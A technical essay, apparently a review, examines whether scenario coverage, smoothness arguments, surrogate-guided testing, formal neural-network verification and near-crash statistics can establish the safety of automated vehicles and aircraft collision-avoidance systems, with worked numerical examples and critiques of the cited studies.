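One rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to collide in the time left. One's own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, and the other aircraft flies level. A conflict means a height difference under 100 feet at the closest approach, so with τ seconds to go it is possible only if the current difference is below 100 + 53τ feet. Beyond about 26 seconds, this limit exceeds 1,500 feet and the rule removes nothing. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

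Together the rules leave 76,416 of the 192,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations against both sets. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.4 percent) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6 percent). The covered combinations had about 300 rows each on average, so the large number of rows had added little coverage. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, and the useful result of the method is the list of 74,415 combinations still to test.

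Stefani and colleagues say their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This is true of the rule about height differences, which rests on what the aircraft can physically do, but not of the rule about aircraft moving apart. For example, if one's own aircraft is 20 feet below the other and descending at 100 feet a minute five seconds before the closest approach, the gap grows to only 28 feet. That is well inside the 100-foot limit for a conflict, but the rule removes this encounter from the tests. The rule also removes cases in which the aircraft are safely separating and bad advice could bring them back together.

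The biggest cut, which keeps the other aircraft level and ignores the earlier advice, removes 99.7 percent of the combinations and is hard to defend as part of a completeness claim. Aircraft do climb and descend towards each other, and the same geometry can produce different advice depending on the earlier advice, which is part of the system's state. An applicant could test all 76,416 remaining combinations and still not know how the system behaves when the other aircraft is climbing. Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. Restoring the two variables would be straightforward but would multiply the number of tests by up to 288.

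The method also leaves out representativeness, the other half of EASA's phrase, because it counts every combination equally, regardless of how often each occurs. Stefani and colleagues would allow engineers to drop very unlikely combinations if the certifying authority agreed.

### When the simulator generates the scenario

In the aircraft example, an engineer can look up which combination a test belongs to. This is harder when a learned simulator, called a world model, generates the surroundings and adapts them to what the car does. A tester may request a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with no pedestrian.

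Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose keeping separate counts of the conditions requested, the conditions that actually occurred, and those that occurred in a usable test. A test isn't usable if it repeats an earlier failure or if the simulator caused the problem, as when a car brakes hard because a piece of the map is missing. Their main measure is

valid coverage = (requested cells with at least one usable test) / (all requested cells).

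If a tester requests 20 cells, 16 of them occur, and three of the 16 occur only in unusable tests, valid coverage is 13/20, or 65 percent. Counting requests would have given 100 percent. To measure how much a chosen set of tests covers, Cui and colleagues combine single features with pairs:

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single features) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs of features).

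The features include operating conditions, interaction type, risk level and how the system failed. The parameter α sets the balance between single features and pairs of features.

They tried the accounting on DriveArena, a simulator that uses a generative model to produce the camera images. They requested 360 short drives with two driving systems, six descriptions of the conditions, and durations of 5 or 7.5 seconds. Of these, 304 ran in full and 56 only in part. In one group of 15, the simulator produced some output but the driving system never responded, so a count of requests would have included 15 drives that did not test the system.

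In a second trial, Cui and colleagues compared ways of choosing 100 events from a set of 1,219 from another simulator. The set included 230 genuine failures of the driving system and 690 events caused by faults in the simulation. Choosing for coverage alone gave a coverage score of 0.243, but 58 of the 100 events were unusable and only 17 were genuine failures. Choosing by risk alone gave 100 genuine failures but a coverage score of 0.092. Their method, which weighs risk, realism and added coverage and penalizes repetition, gave 99 genuine failures, no unusable events and a coverage score of 0.229.

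That result is less impressive than it looks, because the selection rule also subtracts points for events likely to be simulator faults. The labels are also questionable. In a check of 141 events, the labels for simulator faults were all correct, but exact agreement across all categories was only 41 percent, mostly because of disagreements over what counted as a duplicate, which directly affects the count of distinct failures. But the argument for separating requests from results doesn't depend on these labels, and the DriveArena runs support it well.

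Developers have begun to use generated scenes to fill gaps in coverage. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) illustrates how Nuro, an American self-driving company, creates such scenes from written descriptions. A Nuro job notice, *SeniorStaff Systems Engineer*, mentions a coverage programme built on a "hierarchical scenario space", which suggests that Nuro's engineers divide broad scenario types into narrower ones. They face the same accounting problem, since a scene fills a gap only if it contains what its description specifies.

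### Is the coverage argument sound?

Someone who offers full coverage as evidence of safety relies on three premises:

- The listed conditions are the ones that matter to the system.
- The system behaves alike throughout a cell, so one test can stand for the whole cell.
- The tests reached every cell.

If these premises hold and the system passes every test, it works throughout the ODD. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is false.

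The premise that the tests reach every cell is the easiest to check, and it is usually false for detailed lists. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 five-minute drives with up to 200 vehicles and analysed each drive from every vehicle's viewpoint, which gave them 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments. They sorted the segments with a tree of features, which rules out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road.

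The drives reached every class of road features after 12,233 segments. In the full tree, which also includes traffic, weather and time of day, all 113,767 segments from the same drives reached only 26 percent of the classes and missed 3,702. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of classes used to calculate it, and a developer can raise the figure by shortening that list.

Some of the missing classes may be impossible, and the tree can't always show which. But real drivers encounter others every day, such as a stop sign combined with heavy traffic. More random driving would fill such gaps slowly, because most segments fall into a few common classes. With a tree limited to roads and traffic, three quarters of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes observed.

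The made-up cut-in controller shows that a system can pass at one point in a cell and fail at another. If the closing speed is 6 m/s and the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the controller, which brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, collides whenever the gap is below 9 metres. If an engineer tests a bin of gaps from 5 to 15 metres only at 12 metres, the system passes and the cell counts as covered, although 40 percent of the bin's gaps end in a collision.

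Smaller bins would help, but halving the bin width for each of ten parameters multiplies the number of cells by 1,024, and the edge of a failure region will still cut through some of them. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar objection to bins and proposes a statistical model that estimates, for every point in the parameter space, the probability that the system meets its safety requirements. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how the system's behaviour changes between tested points.

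In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor found that dividing a program's inputs into cells beats random testing only when testers draw the cells narrowly around faults they expect, so that a test in the right cell has a good chance of failing. Cells based on weather and road type describe the surroundings instead, and a fault may occupy a tiny part of one cell or extend across hundreds. Even a test that reaches faulty code may pass. Stefani and colleagues cite a software engineering model in which a fault shows up only if the test also disturbs the program's internal state and the disturbance reaches the output.

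**Listing the right conditions.** Engineers can measure coverage only of conditions that someone thought to list. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this problem is more serious for learned systems than for other machines. People describe a domain in terms that make sense to them, while a neural network responds to arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are usually listed because they make driving hard for humans, but they may not be what confuses an image classifier.

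Ryan and McDermid show street art on a building that an object detector classified as a bus. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time. A list with separate entries for pedestrians and cyclists would have appeared complete. Ryan and McDermid think that adding more conditions will "at best" close a few more gaps, and that the extra effort may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained network to find out which situations it handles, though they are unsure whether this is feasible.

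Their paper states a position and reports no experiment. Both examples also fit a milder view, in which human lists are incomplete and engineers improve them after each surprise. With rare failures, though, engineers may learn about a missing entry only after an accident. Stefani and colleagues accept part of the criticism, writing that covering the inputs doesn't guarantee coverage of the network's internal representation, where two similar inputs can end up far apart.

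Engineers can also group scenarios with a neural network. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024), from the robotaxi developer Zoox, describes training a model to reconstruct driving scenarios, then using its internal representation to group similar ones. This reduces the dependence on a handwritten list. But the groups depend on what this model represents as similar, and the system under test may respond to other differences.

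### Why full coverage gives no failure rate

Full coverage doesn't imply that the system passed. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 100 percent coverage of a three-dimensional parameter space (speed, time to collision and road friction) after 1,880 simulated runs at a T-junction. The steering manoeuvres tested avoided a collision 81 percent of the time. The remaining 19 percent isn't a failure rate for real driving, because the runs don't follow the frequencies of real emergencies.

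Suppose, though, that a system passes one test in every cell. Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure probability as

θ = Σ Opᵢ θᵢ, summed over all cells i,

where Opᵢ is the share of real situations that fall in cell i and θᵢ is the failure probability within that cell. Coverage supplies neither number. A single passed test says very little about θᵢ, since a system that fails in half of a cell's situations has an even chance of passing. In the simulated drives of Schallau and colleagues, the most common class of road and traffic made up about 10 percent of all segments. A system that failed in half of those would fail about once in every 20 segments, and with one random test per class it would still have a 50 percent chance of a perfect record.

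Running many tests in each cell and weighting the results would fix this, but the weights come from the operational distribution, which the engineers had hoped to avoid using.

Coverage might still be the better way to find faults and remove them. Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches with a model from software engineering. The system has one fault, which causes a failure in a randomly chosen situation with probability q. If any test reveals the fault, engineers fix it completely and introduce no new one. After t random tests, the expected remaining failure probability is

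q(1 − q)ᵗ.

If the tester selects the tests instead, and each has probability d of hitting the fault, the expected remainder is

q(1 − d)ᵗ.

Selection is better when d is larger than q. For a fault with q = 0.0001 and a budget of 10,000 tests, selection can be much better or much worse.

| Tests | Chance that each test hits the fault | Expected remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | 0.37q |
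| Selected, ten times as likely to hit it | 0.001 | 0.00005q |
| Selected, a tenth as likely to hit it | 0.00001 | 0.90q |

A tester doesn't know d beforehand, and selected tests can easily be worse than random ones. For example, a team that concentrates on emergencies may rarely test the quiet roads where the system misreads a common sign.

Spreading tests evenly over categories can have the same effect. Suppose the tester divides the ODD into 100 logical scenarios and runs 100 tests in each, and the fault lies entirely in one of them. If that scenario accounts for one in 1,000 real situations, the fault affects a tenth of its cases, and 100 tests will almost certainly find it. The expected remaining risk is about 0.00003q. But if the scenario accounts for half of all driving, the fault affects only one in 5,000 of its cases. The 100 tests will probably miss it, which leaves 0.98q, while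 random testing would have put about 5,000 tests there and left 0.37q. The two methods break even when the scenario's share of real driving is one in 100, the same as its share of the tests. (Zhao and colleagues describe the second result as a "lower" remaining risk for selected tests, but their own inequality makes it higher.)

The model is deliberately simpler than real systems, which have many faults and are sometimes repaired incorrectly. But it shows that the better method depends on where the faults are, which nobody knows before testing. Dividing the ODD into categories works best against faults in rare kinds of situation. It works against faults in common situations only if the tester also runs many tests of ordinary driving.

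A developer also can't judge progress by the number of faults found. Tests that give rare combinations as much weight as common ones are likely to find many "5,000-year bugs" like those in the IBM study. Fixing 100 of these would prevent about one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

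## How dense tests must be to rule out a failure between them

A system can pass a test in every category and still fail at a point between two tests. To rule that out, an evaluator needs a reason to believe that nearby scenarios have similar results, and needs tests dense enough for that reason to apply.

### The smoothness argument

For this argument, the evaluator has to record a safety margin for each test, not just whether the system passed. The margin is positive when the system passes and zero or negative when it fails. In the cut-in, it is the smallest distance between the cars.

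Suppose the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between scenarios. Suppose also that every point in the domain lies within a distance d of some test, and that every tested margin is greater than L × d. Then no point in the domain fails. To prove it, take any point x and a test t within d of it, and write m for the margin:

m(x) ≥ m(t) − L × distance(x, t)

m(t) − L × distance(x, t) ≥ m(t) − L × d > 0.

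Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. For the made-up cut-in controller, which waits half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s², the margin in metres is

m = g − 0.5v − 0.125b − (v + 0.5b)² / (2(8 − b)),

where g is the gap, v the closing speed and b the other car's braking. This holds as long as the car in front keeps moving. The full box of cut-ins contains collisions, so no set of tests could clear all of it. Consider instead the part with gaps of 10 to 50 metres, closing speeds up to 6 m/s and braking up to 3 m/s².

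We measure the gap in metres, closing speed in m/s and braking in m/s², and define the distance between two scenarios as the largest of the three numerical differences. The margin is most sensitive at the highest closing speed and the hardest braking, where it changes by 1 metre per unit of gap, 2 metres per unit of closing speed and 2 metres per unit of braking. All three can change at once, so scenarios one unit apart can differ in margin by up to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 metres, and L is 5.

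An evaluator could test gaps of 11, 13 and so on up to 49 metres, closing speeds of 1, 3 and 5 m/s, and braking of 1 and 2 m/s². These 120 tests put every point within one unit of a test, so every tested margin must exceed 5 metres to rule out a collision between tests. The smallest margin is 5.25 metres, at a gap of 11 metres, a closing speed of 5 m/s and braking of 2 m/s². The controller therefore never collides in this part of the domain, even at untested points.

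The value of L came from the formula, but real systems don't have one. An evaluator can estimate L from the steepest change in the margin between neighbouring tests, but the true L may be larger, because the margin could change faster in a narrow failure pocket that the tests missed.

Developers can train a neural network to have a small L. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares proof methods on networks trained this way and on networks with a large L. This training limits how fast the network's output changes, but the margin also depends on the car's dynamics and on what other drivers do.

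### How the number of tests grows

On an even grid, a parameter with range r needs r/(2d) levels, and the number of tests is the product of the level counts for all parameters. With ten levels per parameter, that is 1,000 tests for three parameters and a trillion for twelve.

Tests must also pass by a wider margin as the number of parameters rises. Suppose each parameter changes the margin at a rate of at most 20 metres over its full range. With ten levels per parameter, a scenario can differ from the nearest test by a twentieth of the range in every parameter, and each difference could reduce the margin by up to a metre. Tests must then pass by more than 3 metres with three parameters and more than 12 metres with twelve.

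Uneven spacing reduces the number of tests needed. A test with margin m clears every point closer than m/L, so tests with large margins can be far apart. In the cut-in example, a test at a gap of 18 metres, a closing speed of 3 m/s and braking of 1.5 m/s² has a margin of 15.2 metres and clears everything within 3 units. Three more tests at the same speed and braking, with gaps of 25.5, 36.5 and 47 metres, clear the remaining scenarios with gaps above 15 metres. The evaluator then needs only the 18 grid tests with gaps of 11, 13 and 15 metres, for a total of 22 tests instead of 120.

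The evaluator would start with a coarse grid and add more tests wherever the margins were too small to clear the space between tests. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With twelve parameters, the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios is an eleven-dimensional surface, and ten levels in each direction along it make 100 billion tests. Tests also clear less space near the boundary. With L at 5, a test with a margin of 10 centimetres clears only 0.02 units around it.

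### Where smoothness fails

Image classifiers are the best-known counterexample. Researchers can make a classifier name a different object by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such altered pictures are called adversarial examples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One set of tasks lets each colour value in a picture change by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of digital images. Even for changes this small, the designers had to remove pictures for which a standard attack found an adversarial example.

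Another set of tasks contains failures that its designers hid from standard attacks. Because the tasks are synthetic, they can't show how common such failures are, but they do show that a network can fail on inputs that a competent search is likely to miss.

The margin may vary more smoothly with scenario parameters than with pixels, because a longer gap between two cars changes the picture in a much more ordinary way than an attacker does by choosing the change to every pixel. An evaluator who relies on this smoothness would have to show it for the system under test.

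Planners that switch between manoeuvres pose a more basic problem, because the margin can jump at the switch, and then no finite L exists. Suppose a planner brakes if the gap is above 15 metres and otherwise swerves into the next lane, which is occupied. With a closing speed of 6 m/s and braking of 3 m/s², the car has a margin of 6.1 metres at a gap of 15.1 metres but crashes at a gap of 14.9 metres. An evaluator who knows where the planner switches can apply the argument to each side of the switch separately, but a learned planner may not have a switching rule that anyone can read.

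Real systems make such choices. ACAS Xu, a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, computes five scores and issues the turn advice with the lowest score, so a tiny change in the other aircraft's position can change the advice. Ladner and colleagues also describe a database system in which one network chooses which other network to use. Its designers replaced these networks with one larger network for the contest because the proof programs did not support switching between networks.

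Other road users can make the outcome chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have little in common. For example, if one driver hesitates, another may go first, which changes every later position. If differences double every second, one centimetre becomes about 10 metres after ten seconds. This makes L about 1,000 times larger, so with three parameters the evaluator needs about a billion times as many tests. Shorter scenarios reduce the problem but leave out later events.

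### Testing one step at a time

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, examine single time steps instead of long drives. Their method uses a set of states that count as safe, such as all combinations of two cars' speeds and a long enough gap between them. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set at the next time step, a car that starts inside never leaves. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. The set must also contain no collisions, because the states in which a crash has become inevitable can form an invariant set too.

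For a simulation without randomness, Weng and colleagues first count the tests needed on a grid. If the set has n dimensions and volume V, putting every state within δ of a test takes at least V/(2δ)ⁿ runs, so the number of runs again grows exponentially with n. Their second count uses random starting states and the formula behind the 3/p rule. If 4,603 runs all stay inside the set, the evaluator can be 99 percent confident that at most one state in 1,000 leads out of it, however many parameters there are.

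The result doesn't rule out a failure between tests, because that small share of states may still lead out. Weng and colleagues note that the same share leaves a larger failing region in a larger domain.

The share also applies only to a single step and to the distribution from which the evaluator drew the starting states. A ten-second drive at ten steps a second has 100 steps, and if traffic tends to push cars towards the bad states, many more than one drive in 1,000 may reach a bad state.

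Weng and colleagues reduce the work by testing only near the edge of the set. If the gap can shrink by at most 18 metres per second and a step lasts a tenth of a second, a state whose gap exceeds the minimum by more than 1.8 metres can't cross the edge in one step. They also need to try only the actions of other road users that push the state furthest towards the edge. Testing only near the edge removes less of the work as the number of parameters grows. If the edge layer covers 5 percent of each parameter's range at each end, it fills 27 percent of a box with three parameters and 72 percent of a box with twelve.

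The method assumes that the evaluator can start a run from any state, which is realistic only in a simulator. The grid count also assumes that the system under test always reacts the same way to a given state, that the other traffic follows a fixed rule, and that nothing else varies at random. Without these assumptions, one run from each state is not enough, so Weng and colleagues run the simulation repeatedly from a grid of starting states, with the other traffic acting at random, and again obtain a bound on a share.

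A planner that remembers earlier images may react differently to the same visible positions. The evaluator would have to include the planner's memory in the state or treat the variation in its reactions as a disturbance.

### Choosing the next test near the failure boundary

Evaluators can also use the results so far to choose the next test. They fit a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of untested scenarios. Many use a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that results at nearby points are correlated and that the correlation fades with distance at a certain rate. This assumption is a weaker version of the smoothness premise, since it makes a sudden change between two close tests unlikely rather than impossible.

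Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, run tests in rounds of three and refit the surrogate after each round:

- The first test goes where the surrogate is most uncertain.
- The second goes to the estimated failure boundary, where the surrogate gives failure a probability of about one half.
- The third is a random draw from the scenarios in which the surrogate predicts failure, with common scenarios more likely to come up.

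For the first two tests, early rounds favour scenarios that are common in operation. This preference fades, so the search eventually reaches the rest of the domain.

They applied this to a neural network intended to find the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produced the images from two parameters, the angle of approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The network failed, meaning it missed the runway, in 571 of 999 runs. The same number of random draws from the operational distribution, which concentrates on approaches near 3 degrees, would have produced about 6 failures. Weighted by that distribution, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent, and it settled after just over 400 runs.

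Moss and colleagues compared rules for choosing tests on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other, and a budget of 90 runs. Testing only at the estimated boundary gave a failure probability that was wrong by 94 percent, because that rule tends to keep refining one region and miss the other. Exploration, which means testing where the surrogate is most uncertain, gave an error of 4.4 percent by itself. All three rules together gave 3.6 percent, so exploration accounted for most of the accuracy in this problem.

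A surrogate can still miss a region of failures that no test has come near. On three artificial problems with known answers, it classified at least 99.8 percent of the space correctly after 999 runs, but nobody knows the true boundary for the runway detector, so its accuracy there can't be checked the same way. The task is also fairly easy with only two parameters. Spread over an even grid, 999 runs would test about 32 values of each parameter if there were two parameters, but fewer than two values of each if there were twelve.

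In 2026 the assurance company DNV recommended the same strategy for autonomous ships, drones and robots. Its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that the most useful tests lie near the boundary, where a small change in conditions may separate a safe result from a failure. It summarises experiments from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026).

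In one example, a simplified model had marked some combinations of speed and distance as safe for a car with adaptive cruise control, assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s². Dietrich and colleagues then tested the car with braking of 3 m/s². The failures filled about 0.8 percent of the supposedly safe set, in a thin strip along its edge, and the surrogate found the strip.

In the other experiment, a simulated drone with twelve state variables had to stay between two heights. Only the variables related to height mattered, so the surrogate could describe the failures in two dimensions, but it still missed some. To allow for this, Dietrich and colleagues draw some of the tests from the operational distribution and calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that holds even if the surrogate is wrong. DNV adds that the limit depends on a realistic enough simulator, a suitable operational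 distribution and the statistical conditions behind the calculation.

### Proving a whole cell safe

Formal verification can rule out every failure in a cell. The verification program uses the network's weights instead of test results, so nobody has to guess L. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe the usual method. The program starts with a range for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take. If the output range contains only safe values, the whole cell is safe.

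The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x + y, another computes x − y, and a third adds the two results. The sum is always 2x, so it lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each of the first two neurons, then adds these to get −4 to 4 for the third. Better programs also track how each neuron depends on the inputs, which gives the exact range here.

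If the range is still too wide, the program can split the cell and repeat the calculation for each part, a procedure called branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the procedure finishes when the program has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. It may also run out of time, since in the worst case the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between scale and completeness. A fast program may end with "unknown", while one that always reaches an answer may take far too long.

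The tasks in the 2026 contest give an idea of the sizes that researchers now attempt.

| Task | Network parameters | Inputs | Region to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The entire bounded state space |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
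| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one picture |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them |

A task can be included in the contest without any program having solved it, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network. They identify GPU memory as the practical limit, and they split the network's weights across two GPUs.

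Only the safety certificates cover a whole domain. The program must prove forward invariance, the property that Weng and colleagues sample, for every state within the bounds. But these networks are tiny. The proof also relies on a model of how the controlled system moves, so it applies to the real system only if that model is accurate.

For cameras, the cells are extremely small. Covering one metre of movement in a single direction with MetaRoom cells that extend 0.01 millimetres either way would take 50,000 proofs. The MetaRoom task also lets each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest value during the movement, so each proof has to cover many pictures that no camera would take.

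Pixel ranges describe many real changes poorly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that weather changes often can't be expressed this way, and suggests using a generative model to produce the variation. Similarly, in one of the contest's tasks, a network takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle ahead at that distance. The program must prove that a second network reads the distance correctly from the image. The cell is then a range of distances, like the gap in the cut-in, but the proof covers only images that the first network can generate.

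The proof programs can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues therefore warn that verdicts very close to a failure boundary can depend on numerical details.

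The National Academies describe verification as "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models, partly because researchers test their methods on small images such as those in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 was still among the contest's main tasks in 2026. The Academies also consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

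## Near-accidents and what they reveal about accidents

Neither proofs nor dense tests can yet cover a whole driving system that relies on cameras, so evaluators also look for evidence in tests that the system passes. A car passes whether it stops 10 centimetres or 10 metres short of a pedestrian, but nobody would treat the two results as equal. The closer stop is a near-accident, an event that avoids an accident by less than a stated margin of time, distance or required braking.

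### Three measures of closeness

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if both kept moving as predicted, usually at their present speed and in their present direction. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits it to Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most used measure. For a car following another, with a gap g and a closing speed v,

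TTC = g / v.

A 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a TTC of 2 seconds.

Required deceleration is the gentlest steady braking that avoids the collision. A car that brakes at a rate a needs v/a seconds to remove the closing speed, and in that time the gap shrinks by v²/(2a). Setting this equal to the gap gives

a = v² / (2g).

In the same case, the car must brake at 100/40 = 2.5 m/s² if the car in front keeps its speed. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s² and is still moving, the car behind must brake at 5.5 m/s², although the TTC calculated from present speeds is still 2 seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, also defines a brake threat number, which is the required braking divided by the braking available. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², the number is 2.5/8 = 0.31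 when the car in front keeps its speed.

When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the first leaving the shared area and the second entering it. If a cyclist leaves at 10.0 seconds and a car enters at 10.8 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Engineers measure it after the event, so they don't have to predict anyone's movement.

These measures can disagree about whether an event was close.

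| Encounter | TTC | Required braking | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m gap, closing at 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | – |
| Slow queue: 1.4 m gap, closing at 1 m/s | 1.4 s | 0.36 m/s² | – |
| Stopped traffic on a motorway: 60 m gap, closing at 30 m/s | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | – |
| Two cars cross a junction at steady speeds, half a second apart | infinite | 0 | 0.5 s |

Many engineers count a TTC of 1.5 seconds or less as safety-critical. That rule counts the slow queue as a near-accident but not the motorway case, even though the motorway driver has to brake almost as hard as in an emergency stop. At the junction, the cars would have collided if the first had been a little more than half a second later, but their TTC was infinite throughout because they were never on course to collide. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* warns that TTC is much less valid at intersections than for one car following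 another.

### What near-accidents offer an evaluator

Near-accidents are much more frequent than accidents. The 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers in instrumented cars, contains 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents, according to VTTI, a transport research institute at Virginia Tech. An event rate based on 69 events has a standard error of about 12 percent, compared with under 4 percent for one based on 761.

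Near-accidents also give a graded signal. When the gap in the cut-in example shrinks from 12 metres to 10, the made-up controller still passes, but its margin falls from 3 metres to 1, so an evaluator can see that smaller gaps lead towards failure. Algorithms that search a simulator for near-accidents depend on this signal.

Near-accidents are harder to define than accidents, though. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* points out that a near-crash has no impact, injury or damage to measure, and people can perceive the same event very differently.

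To infer anything about accidents from near-accidents, an evaluator has to assume that both have the same causes. The two must also lie on one continuous scale, so that a slightly smaller margin turns a near-accident into an accident. If the evaluator estimates the number of accidents by multiplying the number of near-accidents by a known ratio, that ratio must also be the same in the new setting as in the one where it was measured.

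The evidence for these premises is mixed. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) used manual severity ratings of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger American driving study. It supports using near-crashes in place of crashes to study moderate and severe events, but leaves their validity for extreme crashes to future work. In the 100-Car data, near-crashes in which a driver almost hit the car in front differed greatly from crashes in which the driver hit it.

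### Extrapolating from close events to collisions

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. Traffic researchers use it to estimate how often conflicts become collisions, without needing a ratio from past crashes. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, describe the common version, which works as follows:

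1. For each encounter, the researcher records the smallest TTC and puts a minus sign in front of it. Larger values are then more dangerous, and a collision is at zero.
2. The researcher chooses a threshold u, such as −1.5 seconds, and keeps only the encounters above it. A threshold far from zero lets in ordinary driving, while one close to zero leaves too little data.
3. For a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The researcher fits its two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ. The chance that an excess is larger than y is then (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).
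4. A collision is an excess of −u, so the chance that a conflict beyond the threshold becomes a collision is R = (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).
5. Multiplying R by the number of such conflicts per hour gives the expected number of collisions per hour.

Suppose u is −1.5 seconds, σ is 0.4 and ξ is −0.2. Then R is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. If 100 hours of traffic contain 200 conflicts beyond the threshold, the researcher would expect a collision about once every 500 hours.

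The answer depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. If ξ were −0.1, R would be about one in 110. If ξ were −0.3, the fitted distribution would end before it reached zero, so the predicted number of collisions would be zero. The extrapolation therefore replaces the assumption of a stable ratio with the assumption that the tail keeps its shape from the observed conflicts to a collision.

### Two comparisons with crash records

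In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the approach at 12 intersections with traffic lights in Indiana. They filmed each for eight hours and measured PETs between crossing vehicles frame by frame, because automatic video systems were not accurate enough. They predicted four years of right-angle collisions and compared the predictions with daytime crash records from 1997 to 2000, which they had not used to fit the models.

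Songchitruksa and Tarko used an older version of the method, which divides the recording into blocks and keeps only the most extreme values in each. Their blocks were 15 minutes long, and they kept up to three values from each. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023) notes that keeping only one value per block can waste data.

| PETs of 6 s or less in 8 hours | Recorded crashes in 4 years | Predicted crashes |
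|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 |
| 54 | 3 | 0 |
| 69 | 4 | 0 |
| 79 | 1 | 0 |
| 98 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 104 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 106 | 7 | 0 |
| 116 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 268 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 311 | 18 | 35.6 |
| 327 | 7 | 387 |

The recorded count fell within the model's 95 percent interval at nine of the 12 sites, but most of the intervals were too wide to be useful. At the site where the model predicted 9.6 crashes, the interval ran from 0 to 657. The standard errors of ξ were between 0.06 and 0.23, large enough to change a prediction from frequent crashes to none.

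Songchitruksa and Tarko attribute the prediction of 387 crashes to queues. At busy times, traffic backed up into the intersection, and slow cars followed each other through the shared area with very short PETs. The researchers had removed some of these events before fitting the model. Near-accidents in a slow queue have different causes from those at full speed, so the premise of common causes does not hold at this site.

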